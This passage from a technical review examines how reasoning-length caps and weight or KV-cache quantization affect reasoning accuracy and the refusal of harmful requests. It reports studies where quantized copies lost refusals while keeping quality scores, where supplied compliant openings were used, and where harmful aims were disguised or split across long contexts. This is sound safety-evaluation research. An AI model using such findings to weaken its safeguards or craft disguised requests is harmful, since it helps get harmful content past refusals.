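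Some of the apparent benefit of ending reasoning early may come from a larger token allowance. In *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026), ending the reasoning at 512 tokens and then allowing an answer clearly reduced unfinished replies in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task. But the total allowance also rose from 512 to 2,012 tokens, so the test does not isolate the effect of ending the reasoning early.

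### Models trained under a cap

Developers often cap reasoning during reinforcement learning too, because long traces make training expensive. In their main experiment, Zavidnyi and colleagues tested the effect of this by training three small models on mathematics with caps of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They gave no reward to replies that reached the cap without an answer. They then tested the models on AIME with much larger token limits.

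The Qwen model trained with a 4,000-token cap scored 34.8 points higher than the original when both were limited to 4,000 tokens, but 30.2 points lower when both were allowed 64,000. With the higher limit, it used only about 5,000 tokens on average, compared with the original's 27,300. Removing its final answer and appending "Wait" made it write more but did not improve its AIME score at 64,000 tokens.

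The damage seems to come from training that rewards truncated reasoning. In another test, the researchers trained the model on correct traces of at most 4,000 tokens. It scored 4.3 points above the original model at 64,000 tokens when those traces had ended naturally, but 38.4 points below it when the researchers had truncated longer traces and forced an answer.

For a model like this, a test of whether quantization worsens the effect of a cap could be misleading. A cap near the training limit appears to lower the score only slightly, because training has already lowered the score the model gets with long reasoning. Many of its traces may also have lengths close to the limit, and then even a small increase from quantization could push many of them over. Zavidnyi and colleagues did not test that. They suggest that models given an explicit budget during training might keep more of their ability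 to use extra tokens, which could apply to L1 models.

### The argument for compounding

The argument that low precision makes a cap more expensive has four steps:

1. Low precision makes reasoning traces longer.
2. A fixed cap therefore cuts off more of them.
3. Cut-off traces usually give wrong answers.
4. The joint loss is therefore larger than the sum of the separate losses.

The following numbers are invented to show how this could happen.

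| | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a cap | 90% | 86% |
| Share of traces that finish under the cap | 80% | 65% |
| Accuracy of finished traces | 90% | 86% |
| Accuracy of cut-off traces | 10% | 10% |
| Accuracy under the cap | 74% | 59.4% |

The formula used by Nie and colleagues gives capped scores of 0.80 × 90 + 0.20 × 10 = 74 without quantization and 0.65 × 86 + 0.35 × 10 = 59.4 with it. Quantization alone lowers the score by 4 points and the cap alone lowers it by 16, for a sum of 20. Together they lower it by 90 − 59.4 = 30.6 points, so the interaction is 10.6 points. The combined score is also lower than it would be if the two effects multiplied as ratios of successes (70.7%) or added in log-odds (66.0%).

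A cap leaves finished traces as they were, so its whole cost comes from the others:

cost of the cap = share cut off × (their accuracy if they had continued − their accuracy when cut off)

In the example, this product is 0.20 × (90 − 10) = 16 points at full precision and 0.35 × (86 − 10) = 26.6 points for the quantized copy. The difference, 10.6 points, is the interaction. The losses compound only if the product is larger for the quantized model.

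The evidence that low precision lengthens traces is good at three bits but weaker at four, where well-made copies usually produced only slightly longer traces. The example assumes an effect large enough to push many traces over the cap, so that the share that finish falls from 80% to 65%. A longer average does not guarantee this. If the extra length comes from a few traces that loop for tens of thousands of tokens and would have exceeded the cap anyway, the share cut off stays the same.

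How many traces cross the cap also depends on where it is set. Zavidnyi and colleagues report how often the original Qwen3.5-4B reached each cap on GPQA-Diamond. Their figures also show the effect of doubling every trace's length, since a doubled trace passes 16,000 tokens exactly when the original passes 8,000. Doubling is a far larger increase than most 4-bit copies showed, but it makes the pattern easy to see.

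| Cap | Cut off | Cut off if every trace doubled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4k | 95.8% | 100% | 4 points |
| 8k | 67.0% | 95.8% | 29 points |
| 16k | 16.7% | 67.0% | 50 points |
| 32k | 0.5% | 16.7% | 16 points |
| 64k | 0% | 0.5% | Under 1 point |

Longer traces matter most when the cap is close to the model's usual length. A very tight cap brings back the floor effect. If only 2% and 1% of traces finished in the invented example, the joint loss would be about 3 points smaller than the sum of the separate losses.

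Cut-off traces usually give wrong answers on some tasks but not others, as the forced answers on AIME and GPQA show. If cut-off traces in the example scored 60%, close to the GPQA result, the capped scores would be 84% and 76.9%, and the interaction would shrink from 10.6 points to 3.1. A user can therefore reduce the risk of compounding by setting the software to force an answer at the cap.

Even if the first three steps hold, the conclusion does not necessarily follow. The quantized model may have more traces cut off but lose less accuracy from each, because it would have got fewer of those questions right anyway. The example rules this out by assuming that interrupted traces would have been as accurate as the rest. In practice, interrupted traces come disproportionately from hard questions, where low precision also reduces accuracy more.

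### When the extra reasoning does harm

The extra tokens may instead be reconsideration that makes the model abandon an answer it has already found. A cap would then prevent some of the damage from quantization. These numbers are also invented.

| | Full precision | Quantized |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a cap | 90% | 72% |
| Share of traces that finish under the cap | 80% | 65% |
| Accuracy of finished traces | 90% | 86% |
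| Accuracy of cut-off traces | 30% | 50% |
| Accuracy under the cap | 78% | 73.4% |

Quantization alone lowers the score by 18 points and the cap alone by 12, but together they lower it by only 90 − 73.4 = 16.6 points, not 30. The losses are therefore strongly sub-additive. The cap slightly raises the quantized model's score, from 72% to 73.4%, because the model scores 50% on the traces that the cap interrupts and would have scored (72 − 0.65 × 86) / 0.35 = 46% on them if it had kept reasoning.

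Models do lose correct answers in this way. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) split reasoning traces into lines and forced the model to answer after each one. Qwen3 scored 58.3% on AIME 2025 at its usual length. It would have scored 91.7% if it had always stopped at the first line where the forced answer was correct.

No cap could achieve that, because choosing the right line requires the answer key. Some of the early correct answers may also be luck, as with the overthinking errors, because the method tests hundreds of lines per problem. Caldarella and colleagues tried a practical rule that stopped models that reason about images once their answer had stayed the same for several lines. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% when the rule required five unchanged lines, and to 63.2% when it required two.

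Capping a model's reasoning can still improve its results. *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation* (2026) describes models that had 32,000 tokens in total but had to start answering after a set amount of reasoning. With a suitable reasoning budget, Qwen3-8B and two other models did better than when their reasoning had no separate limit. Part of this gain probably came from leaving enough tokens to write the program. On the harder programming tasks, the larger Qwen models generally kept improving as the reasoning budget grew.

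A cap that helps a full-precision model is not by itself evidence for or against compounding, because the interaction is zero if the cap helps the quantized copy by the same number of points. The case against compounding requires harmful second thoughts to be more common in the quantized copy. Overthinking errors multiplied in the 3-bit AWQ copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which fits this, but the evidence from larger models is much thinner.

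A cap also removes useful rechecking. Zeng and colleagues examined the word "Wait" in a single trace. At token 54, the model used it when noticing a misreading. At token 1,273, the model used it to reopen a step it had already confirmed, which added about 700 tokens. A cap of 1,000 tokens would have removed only the second. If a quantized model makes more real mistakes, however, some of its late rechecking will be necessary.

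Loops would also make the losses sub-additive. A quantized model that repeats itself until it reaches a 32,000-token limit already gets the question wrong, so a shorter cap can't lower its score on that question any further. The score may even rise if the software prompts the model for an answer at the shorter cap.

### Measurements that would separate the two cases

Token inflation and the share of traces cut off don't distinguish these cases. In both invented examples, 20% of the full-precision traces and 35% of the quantized ones reach the cap. But letting the quantized model continue would raise the accuracy of its interrupted traces from 10% to 86% in the first example and lower it from 50% to 46% in the second.

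An experimenter could measure this by running the model at both precisions on the same questions with a very generous limit, then cutting the saved traces at several lengths and forcing an answer each time, as Caldarella and colleagues did. For each cap, this gives the share of traces cut off, their accuracy when interrupted and their accuracy when they continue, which is everything needed to calculate the accuracy lost to the cap.

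It would also help to count how many interrupted traces would answer correctly at the cap but wrongly at the end, and how many would do the reverse. If quantization mainly adds traces of the first kind, the counter-case is right; if it mainly adds traces of the second kind, the argument for compounding is right. Both kinds could increase together, in which case only the difference between them affects the score.

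Rounding may also make the model worse at answering from an unfinished trace, whatever the trace contains. Swapping the partial traces, so that each model answers from the other's, could separate this effect from damage to the reasoning itself. The full-precision model would answer from the quantized model's traces, and the quantized model from the full-precision model's. This method works when the model is not told about the cap, but a model trained to follow a requested length needs a separate run at every length and precision.

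## Refusal of harmful requests at low precision

Low precision can change how often a model refuses harmful requests, but published results differ on the direction of the change. Prasad and Pal found that 4-bit copies of most models complied with such requests no more often than the originals, while other researchers have found copies that refused less than half as often as the originals.

Rounding might weaken the whole model, including its ability to refuse, in which case ordinary quality tests would reveal the damage. Refusal might instead be so fragile that any disturbance as large as rounding shifts it in the same direction, and testing one 4-bit copy would then be a good guide to the others. Or the effect might depend on the particular rounding errors in each copy. Two 4-bit copies of the same model could then differ, with one refusing more often than the original and the other less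 often, so each would need its own safety test.

Nearly all the evidence on how low precision affects refusal comes from chat models, which answer without first writing a reasoning trace.

### Copies that kept their quality and lost refusals

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) tested whether quality scores can stand in for safety tests. The study covers 51 combinations of model and format: six models of 1 to 7 billion parameters at their highest precision, and 45 quantized copies (34 GGUF, five AWQ and six GPTQ). Kadadekar gave each version ordinary tasks, such as summarizing and answering questions, and plainly worded harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset.

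One of the quality measures, BERTScore, compares the meanings of the words in a reply with those in a reference answer. Kadadekar looked for copies whose quality fell by at most 2 percentage points while their refusals fell by at least 10. Nine copies met both criteria, and a tenth missed only because its quality fell by 2.1 points.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
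| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GGUF, Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral 7B | GGUF, Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

A developer who tested safety only if the quality check showed a problem would probably have approved all ten. The quality tasks contain no harmful requests, so a copy can do well on them without refusing anything. The smallest Llama model's score may have risen by 8 points because its replies moved closer to the reference answers in wording or length, rather than because rounding improved the model.

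Kadadekar also checked whether quality and safety fell together as precision dropped. For all 36 pairs of a quality measure and a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. BERTScore and refusals, for example, moved together in three models and in opposite directions in the other three. Each correlation rests on only a few copies of a model, so chance could easily produce this pattern. If the two measures were unrelated, the correlation would have the same sign in all six models in only 1 case out of 32. But a quality measure that is unrelated to safety cannot replace a safety test.

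The sizes of these falls are less certain than their direction. Kadadekar counted refusals both by matching keywords and with a judge model, and for one copy the two counts differed by 65 points. The judge's largest changes were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, below the largest falls in the table. For Q3_K_S the judge's largest change was 8 points, which would not meet the 10-point definition. No human labelled the replies, but a second judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, agreed with the first on 89.9% of 11,470 replies. Kadadekar reports that using this second judge left all ten classifications unchanged.

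The format mattered more than the nominal number of bits. Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies kept their quality but refused fewer harmful requests, while no copy in the 4-bit GGUF preset Q4_K_M changed by more than 2.7 points according to the judge. The GGUF copies ran in different software from the others, which may explain part of the gap. General weakness explains some failures, since the AWQ and GPTQ copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost quality and also refused fewer harmful requests, but it cannot easily explain the ten in the table.

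### Three models with paired prompts

These results don't show whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Kaya tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and a version of Qwen3-4B that does not write reasoning traces. The main 4-bit copies used round-to-nearest quantization with a separate scale for every 64 weights. Each copy received the same prompts as its original, and 8-bit copies served as a control. Kaya wrote down the main tests before collecting the data for them.

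In one setting, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue, to test how easily it could be made to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. In the other, the model wrote the whole reply to each of 400 adversarial prompts, which disguise a request with tactics that people have used on real systems. The table gives the change, in points, in replies that a judge model labelled harmful or compliant.

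| Setting | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these changes are statistically significant, and they go in opposite directions. With a supplied start, Qwen2.5-3B wrote harmful continuations to 24.2% of requests at four bits, up from 18.0% (95% interval for the increase, 2.8 to 9.8 points). With a free start, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of the adversarial prompts, down from 45.0% (95% interval for the decrease, 6.2 to 14.0 points). None of the main 8-bit copies showed a significant change.

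Small sets of prompts can give misleading results. On an earlier set of 200 adversarial prompts, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B had complied 10 percentage points more often than the original. On the 400 new prompts, the difference was only 3.8 points and was no longer significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

The Llama copy seems to have become warier of the style of adversarial prompts, not better at recognizing harm. Its refusal rate on harmless requests written in that style rose from 9.5% to 15.2%, while its refusal rate on the plainly worded safe requests in XSTest hardly changed. Kaya had not planned this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

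A general loss of ability does not explain the pattern here either. Kaya measured lost ability by how much less probability each copy assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. Llama-3.2-3B lost the least of the three models at four bits but had the largest change in compliance. The copy of Qwen2.5-3B in MXFP4, another 4-bit format, lost more by this measure than any other working copy, yet its rate of harmful continuations changed by only −0.7 points. Kaya ran no benchmark of skill, which might have given a different result.

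### Shuffled, mirrored and scaled errors

To separate the pattern of the rounding error from its size, Kaya calculated the error E for each matrix of weights W, where E is the 4-bit value minus the original. Adding E to W reproduces the 4-bit copy. Kaya then built versions of each model with altered errors. Applied to the four weights from the earlier rounding example, the method gives these values:

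| Version | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, W | −0.62 | −0.11 | 0.33 | 0.88 |
| 4-bit copy, W + E | −0.60 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Mirrored, W − E | −0.64 | −0.12 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| Shuffled within the group | −0.65 | −0.09 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| Half the error, W + E/2 | −0.61 | −0.105 | 0.315 | 0.89 |
| Twice the error, W + 2E | −0.58 | −0.09 | 0.27 | 0.92 |

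The mirrored and shuffled versions change the weights by exactly as much as rounding does. Kaya made three shuffled versions of each model and three more with random noise of the same size in place of E. If any change of that size affected refusal in the same way, refusal in all of these versions should have shifted in the same direction as in the 4-bit copy.

| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, supplied start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
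|---|---|---|
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Full error (the 4-bit copy) | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Shuffled error, average of three | +0.6 | −4.8 |
| Random noise, average of three | +0.2 | +2.5 |

Six random versions of the rounding error produced average changes of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Mirroring the error reversed the direction of both changes, and larger errors caused larger changes. Kaya concludes that each change depends on the specific rounding error.

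The mirrored version also allows a rough division of the effect. Half the difference between the real and mirrored results is the part that reverses with the sign of the error, and half their sum is the part that does not. For Llama-3.2-3B this gives

(−10.3 − 3.7) / 2 = −7.0 points that reverse

(−10.3 + 3.7) / 2 = −3.3 points that do not

Up to a third of the fall could therefore come from a general response to disturbance. The shuffled versions of this model also suggest this, since their average change was nearly half the real one, but three versions are too few to be conclusive.

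The experiment also doesn't show that rounding harms refusal more than random noise does. Llama's six random versions changed refusal by −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of 5.0. The 4-bit copy is about 1.8 standard deviations from their average, so another random disturbance could plausibly match it. For Qwen2.5-3B, the gap is 2.8 standard deviations. The effect of almost any small, fixed disturbance should grow with its size and reverse with its sign, and Kaya did not scale or mirror the random versions. A cautious reading is that every quantized copy carries one fixed disturbance, which may raise or lower refusal by an amount that can't be predicted from the disturbance's size.

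The half-size error changed the log probability that Llama-3.2-3B gave to ordinary text by only 0.005 per token, but the model already complied 5.8 points less often. Tests on ordinary text may therefore give little warning of changes in compliance.

Other 4-bit methods gave mixed results. AWQ reproduced most of the increase in Qwen2.5-3B's compliance (+4.8 points) but not the fall in Llama-3.2-3B's (+1.0). GPTQ lowered Llama-3.2-3B's compliance by 5.2 points and failed outright on Qwen2.5-3B. Q4_K_M did not significantly change either model's compliance, which matches the result from Kadadekar's judge. Q4_K_M's extra bits don't explain its result, because a round-to-nearest copy of Qwen2.5-3B with the same 5.0 bits per weight still complied 4.1 points more often.

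### Errors in the labels

These figures depend on a judge model's labels, which Kaya checked by labelling 400 pairs of replies from the supplied-start test by hand, with the copy that wrote each reply hidden. The human labels agreed with the judge model's on 78 to 90% of replies. For Qwen2.5-3B, the judge model classed 21.1% of replies as harmful, while Kaya's labels put the figure at 38.3%, so the judge model missed many harmful replies.

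Most of the disagreement concerned replies that reached the 128-token limit, as 85% of the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B replies did. Many opened with a cautious preamble, began to comply and were then cut off. In the human labels, such a reply counted as harmful once it had clearly begun to help, while the judge usually required the harmful content itself. The limit does not seem to have caused the changes, because when Kaya tripled it on a subset of 150 prompts, the increase for Qwen2.5-3B went from 4.0 to 6.0 points and the fall for Llama-3.2-3B stayed at 10.7. Any safety test with a tight token limit will have the same problem of how to label unfinished replies.

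The human labels are good evidence that Qwen2.5-3B's harmful replies increased, but poor evidence of how much. They put the increase at 19.4 points instead of 6.2. Kaya labelled all 101 pairs of replies to which the judge had given different labels. In those, the 4-bit copy wrote the only harmful reply 34 times and the original 9 times, a net difference of 25 prompts out of 562, or 4.4 points. The other 15 points come from a sample of 50 pairs whose replies the judge had labelled the same. Half of that sample represents 393 prompts, so each pair in that half counts as about 16, and five of them could produce nearly all of the 15 points. The interval is therefore wide, from 6.0 to 33.4 points.

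The human labels do not cover Llama-3.2-3B's fall on adversarial prompts, but a second automated judge, Llama Guard 3, also measured a fall, of 7.2 points. One person labelled all the pairs that do have human labels, so agreement between labellers could not be measured.

In the 8-bit control, labels changed in both directions and these changes largely cancelled out, which helps in judging the size of the changes at four bits. This table shows how often a prompt's label differed between two runs of the supplied-start test.

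| Runs compared | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Original and 8-bit copy, temperature zero | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Original and 4-bit copy, temperature zero | 18.0% | 18.5% |
| Original run twice with random sampling | 15.1% | 18.9% |
| Original and 4-bit copy, both with random sampling | 18.1% | 19.4% |

Reducing Llama-3.2-3B to 4-bit precision changed 18.5% of labels, but as many changed from safe to harmful as from harmful to safe. With random sampling, the 4-bit copy differed from the original barely more than repeated runs of the original differed from each other.

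### Rounding the KV cache

In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the stored keys and values. They ran eleven chat models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters on 1,894 prompts, of which 541 tested instruction-following and the rest mainly safety. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench's 520 requests refused, for each of seven models.

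| Model | 16-bit cache | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.1 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 17.7 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 93.8 | 91.9 | 47.7 | 14.4 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 91.9 | 88.5 | 74.6 | 16.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.1 | 94.4 | 96.3 | 40.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 99.0 | 98.8 | 98.3 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.8 | 99.0 | 98.1 | 1.5 |

With a 4-bit cache, refusal rates changed by less than 4 points in ten of the eleven models but collapsed in Qwen2.5-7B. Every model lost a large share of its refusals with a 2-bit cache. Xu and colleagues conclude that no single precision is safe for all models, but at four bits or above, only the Qwen2.5-7B results in the table support this.

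They also argue that the collapse is "silent", meaning that perplexity gives no warning. Their main example is Mistral-7B, which they describe as losing 15.2% of its refusals at four bits while perplexity rose by only 3%. That figure counts requests that the original refused and the quantized version answered:

lost refusals = (refused before, answered after) / (refused before)

After rounding, the model answered 50 of the 328 requests that the original had refused, but this count leaves out changes in the other direction. Total refusals fell only to 322, so the rounded model must have refused about 44 requests that the original had answered. The refusal rate fell by a net 1 percentage point or so. As with Kaya's 8-bit copies, much of the change may be labels switching in both directions.

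Qwen2.5-7B did refuse fewer harmful requests, but the damage was easy to detect because perplexity rose from 6.5 to about 45,000. Liu and colleagues had found that a 4-bit cache ruined a distilled Qwen model of the same size at mathematics because of the very large constants in its keys, and the same weakness probably caused this collapse. The judge's labels are also odd, since they show this version refusing 97% of the safe requests in XSTest while answering most of the harmful ones in AdvBench. People who labelled a sample of the AdvBench replies agreed with the judge, so the fall in refusals is not just a labelling error, but a model this damaged is failing at much more than safety.

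Comparing other models at three bits gives better evidence against relying on perplexity. Yi-1.5-9B's refusals fell by 17 points when its perplexity rose by about a quarter, while Llama-3.1-8B refused slightly more often even though its perplexity rose almost fivefold. At two bits, general weakness fits the results well, since models both answered harmful requests and refused harmless ones. Yi-1.5-9B, for example, went from refusing 2% of harmless requests to refusing 85%.

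Models can refuse fewer harmful requests even at 8-bit precision. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B in vLLM, a common program for serving models, and tested two 8-bit floating-point formats for the cache. Refusals fell from 99 out of 100 requests to 93 with the more precise format and 69 with the other.

The cache matters more to a reasoning model because it grows with the trace. In a 4-bit copy of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the cache takes up more memory than the weights after about 18,000 tokens, so someone who needs long traces on a small machine has a strong reason to compress it. Compression rounds the cache entries, and the model then has to read a harmful request, and everything it has written about that request, from those rounded entries.

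When Xu and colleagues placed 512 to 8,192 tokens of unrelated encyclopedic text before the requests, the safety loss did not systematically worsen with length. However, that text was not the model's own reasoning, and no reply could exceed 256 tokens, so the study did not test whether a rounded cache makes a reasoning model less safe over a long trace.

### Where refusal might be vulnerable

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in chat models depends largely on a single direction in the activations, the thousands of numbers a layer computes. A direction is a fixed pattern across these numbers, and removing this one makes a model comply. If h is the list of activations and r is the direction scaled to length one, the projection h · r measures how strongly the pattern is present.

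Rounding barely changes the direction itself. Kadadekar compared the direction in AWQ and GPTQ copies with that in the original models and found a cosine similarity above 0.97 in every case, where 1 means identical, even in the copies that lost most of their refusals.

Rounding could still move the model's activations along the direction. Kaya found that the projection fell by 0.80 in the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B, which had become more compliant, and rose by 0.13 in the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, which had become less compliant. The mirrored errors moved the projections the opposite way. But MXFP4 lowered Qwen2.5-3B's projection by 0.61 without making it more compliant, and doubling Llama's rounding error lowered its projection even though the model became still less compliant. The projection therefore doesn't predict which copies will change.

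Refusal also seems to depend heavily on the first few tokens of a reply, as Qi and colleagues reported in 2025. A model usually continues as it began, whether it opened with an apology or by agreeing to help. Kaya's results partly fit this. At four bits, harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B rose from 1.6% to 4.3% with no supplied tokens, from 10.9% to 17.6% with two, and from 18.0% to 24.2% with eight. Llama-3.2-3B's fall on adversarial prompts disappeared when Kaya supplied a generic agreeable opening, so the fall depended on the model choosing its own opening.

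Kadadekar measured how much rounding changed the uncertainty of the first token, but this did not distinguish the dangerous copies from the others. The wording of refusals was more informative, because copies that refused less often also opened their remaining refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar combined four such features into an index that flagged all ten dangerous copies and cleared 23 of the 45 copies tested. Kadadekar chose the index's weights and thresholds using the same 45 copies, so it may do worse on new ones. The index also requires replies to harmful requests, and a tester who has those can count the refusals directly.

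A third account concerns individual neurons. Kadadekar picked out the 5% of neurons in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts. Quantization error was 1.39 times as large in these neurons as in the rest, which could make refusal more fragile than other behaviour. However, the ratio was about the same in copies that still refused harmful requests, so it doesn't explain why some copies failed to refuse.

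All three accounts come from models that start answering at once. A reasoning model first generates a reasoning trace, which may analyze a request at length before the model refuses or complies. Supplying or disturbing the first few tokens might therefore affect refusal less, unless a cap on reasoning length forces the model to answer almost immediately.

### Repairs

The best-measured fixes are for the KV cache, and they reduce rounding error where it does the most damage. In Qwen2.5-7B, rounding only the first layer's cache to three bits removed 69% of refusals on a small test set. Keeping the first two layers at 16 bits and the rest at four cut the share of lost refusals on AdvBench from 90.3% to 1.9% and increased the cache's memory use by 7%. For Gemma-2-9B with a 2-bit cache, giving each group of 64 channels its own scale cut the share of lost refusals from 92.0% to 2.7% and used about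 3% more memory. The fixes were less effective in other models. In Mistral-7B, for example, the same method only cut the share from 15.2% to 7.3%.

Xu and colleagues choose between these repairs with a measure called Per-Channel Reduction. They round the most sensitive layer twice, once with a single scale for the whole layer and once with a scale for each channel, and calculate

reduction = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with one scale)

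A high value suggests that a few outlier channels had widened the spacing of the quantization grid, so rounding erased detail in smaller channels that refusal depends on. Separate scales should remove 99% of the squared rounding error in those smaller channels if their range is a tenth of the largest, but only 19% if it is nine tenths.

The measure correctly predicted that finer scales would help, but they nearly always do. It predicted the size of the benefit less well. DeepSeek-7B had a reduction of 87.5%, but a cache method with finer scales prevented only 22% of the model's lost refusals at two bits.

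Researchers have proposed ways to restore a model's safety behaviour while its weights are being quantized or afterwards. In 2026, Tan and colleagues introduced Q-realign, which does this as part of quantization. Neither Kadadekar nor Kaya tested such a method, so their results don't show whether it would have helped the copies that failed. Kaya recommends using eight bits where memory allows and otherwise comparing each 4-bit copy with its original.

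## Refusal of harmful requests when reasoning is short

Limiting the length of a model's reasoning could change whether it refuses a harmful request. Shorter reasoning increased refusals in some published experiments and reduced them in others. Much of this disagreement comes from differences in the requests and in how the experimenters shortened the reasoning.

### Two claims about longer traces

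*RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical version of the claim that reasoning gives a model room to notice that a request is harmful and to recall the rules it learned in training. It treats a disguised request as a harmful aim mixed with k harmless ideas, and a reasoning trace as a series of steps, some of which judge whether an idea is safe. The paper proves that, in a highly simplified network, the minimum number of safety judgements that leads to a refusal grows in proportion to k. A cap on reasoning length could therefore stop a model before it has written enough of them. This result gives a reason why length might matter, but no estimate of how much.

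The rival claim is that a longer trace gives harmful content more chances to appear. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, suppose that every token has a probability of at least p of being harmful, whatever came before it. A trace of L tokens then contains harmful text with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 1 in 10,000, the formula gives 1% for 100 tokens, 5% for 512 and 80% for 16,000. Like the earlier formula for accumulating errors, it treats all steps as alike, which they are not. Once a model has begun to refuse, the chance that its next token is harmful may drop to almost nothing. The formula also covers only the reasoning trace, and a model can work through a harmful method there and still decline to give it in the answer.

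### Three ways to shorten reasoning

Reasoning can be short because software cuts the trace off midway, because the model was trained to be brief, or because reasoning is switched off and the model answers from the prompt alone.

Wu and colleagues controlled trace length with budget forcing. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) cut traces off at several points and also switched reasoning off. *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) did the same. *SafeRBench* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) changed the reasoning-effort setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

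None of these groups tested a model trained specifically to keep its reasoning traces short, though the effort setting comes close. Balaji and colleagues tested the L1 models, which were trained this way.

### Harm that the model has to infer

The best evidence that longer reasoning helps comes from requests whose harm is not obvious. Fu and colleagues split each of 100 harmful requests from AdvBench into pieces, none of which stated the whole aim. They scattered the pieces through up to 64,000 tokens of unrelated books and ended with a neutral question, so the model had to combine the pieces to identify the harmful aim. A judge model scored each reply from 1 to 5. The safety ratio is the share of replies that scored below 5, meaning they did not fully carry out that aim.

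The table gives the safety ratio of gpt-oss-120b, averaged over three ways of dividing the requests.

| Unrelated text | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 91% | 92% |
| 64,000 tokens | 12% | 40% | 63% |

At least one low-effort figure must be wrong, because Fu and colleagues also give 27.0% as the low-effort average over three context lengths. With 72% and 12% at two of them, the score at the third, 16,000 tokens, would have to be −3%. The general trend is probably sound, since the smaller gpt-oss-20b shows it too. These are its results with 16,000 tokens of context:

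| Effort | Average trace | Safe replies | Did not recognize the harm | Warned but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At roughly four characters per token, the traces average about 80, 490 and 970 tokens. Most of the improvement came between low and medium effort, so a model may not need thousands of tokens to recognize this kind of harm. But the medium-effort traces are complete, and a 512-token cap might cut off a longer trace before it reaches the same conclusion.

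Trouble combining the pieces doesn't explain the failures. When Fu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b harmless aims divided in the same way, it worked out 95 to 100% of them. A model that couldn't combine the pieces would also have looked safer, because it couldn't have carried out the aim. However, higher effort may have made the models more cautious about everything, which the safety ratio would not show.

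The benefit of extra reasoning probably does not extend to openly harmful requests. When a single passage stated the whole request, gpt-oss-120b had a safety ratio of at least 98% at every context length, so there was almost no room for improvement.

These results also come from a low-precision model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company post-trained the models with more than 90% of their parameters in MXFP4, at 4.25 bits each. The card's section on quantization gives no scores for a full-precision version, and Fu and colleagues did not test one. The 51-point fall from high to low effort at 64,000 tokens therefore shows the effect of short reasoning only at about four bits. Testing whether low precision makes that fall larger would require the same comparison at 16 bits.

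### How much of a trace concerns safety

Wei and colleagues studied the content of a model's reasoning rather than its length. They gave Qwen3-1.7B harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, which has plain and disguised requests, and StrataSword, which has three levels of increasingly complex disguise. They then split the model's reasoning traces into sentences and labelled each sentence as related to safety or not.

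| Requests | Average trace, tokens | Safety share when the model refused | Safety share when it complied | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench, plain | 596 | 36.8% | 17.6% | 34% |
| SORRY-Bench, disguised | 743 | 27.9% | 15.7% | 50% |
| StrataSword, level 1 | 371 | 55.1% | 27.2% | 9% |
| StrataSword, level 2 | 712 | 41.9% | 18.7% | 36% |
| StrataSword, level 3 | 1,096 | 24.8% | 6.4% | 58% |

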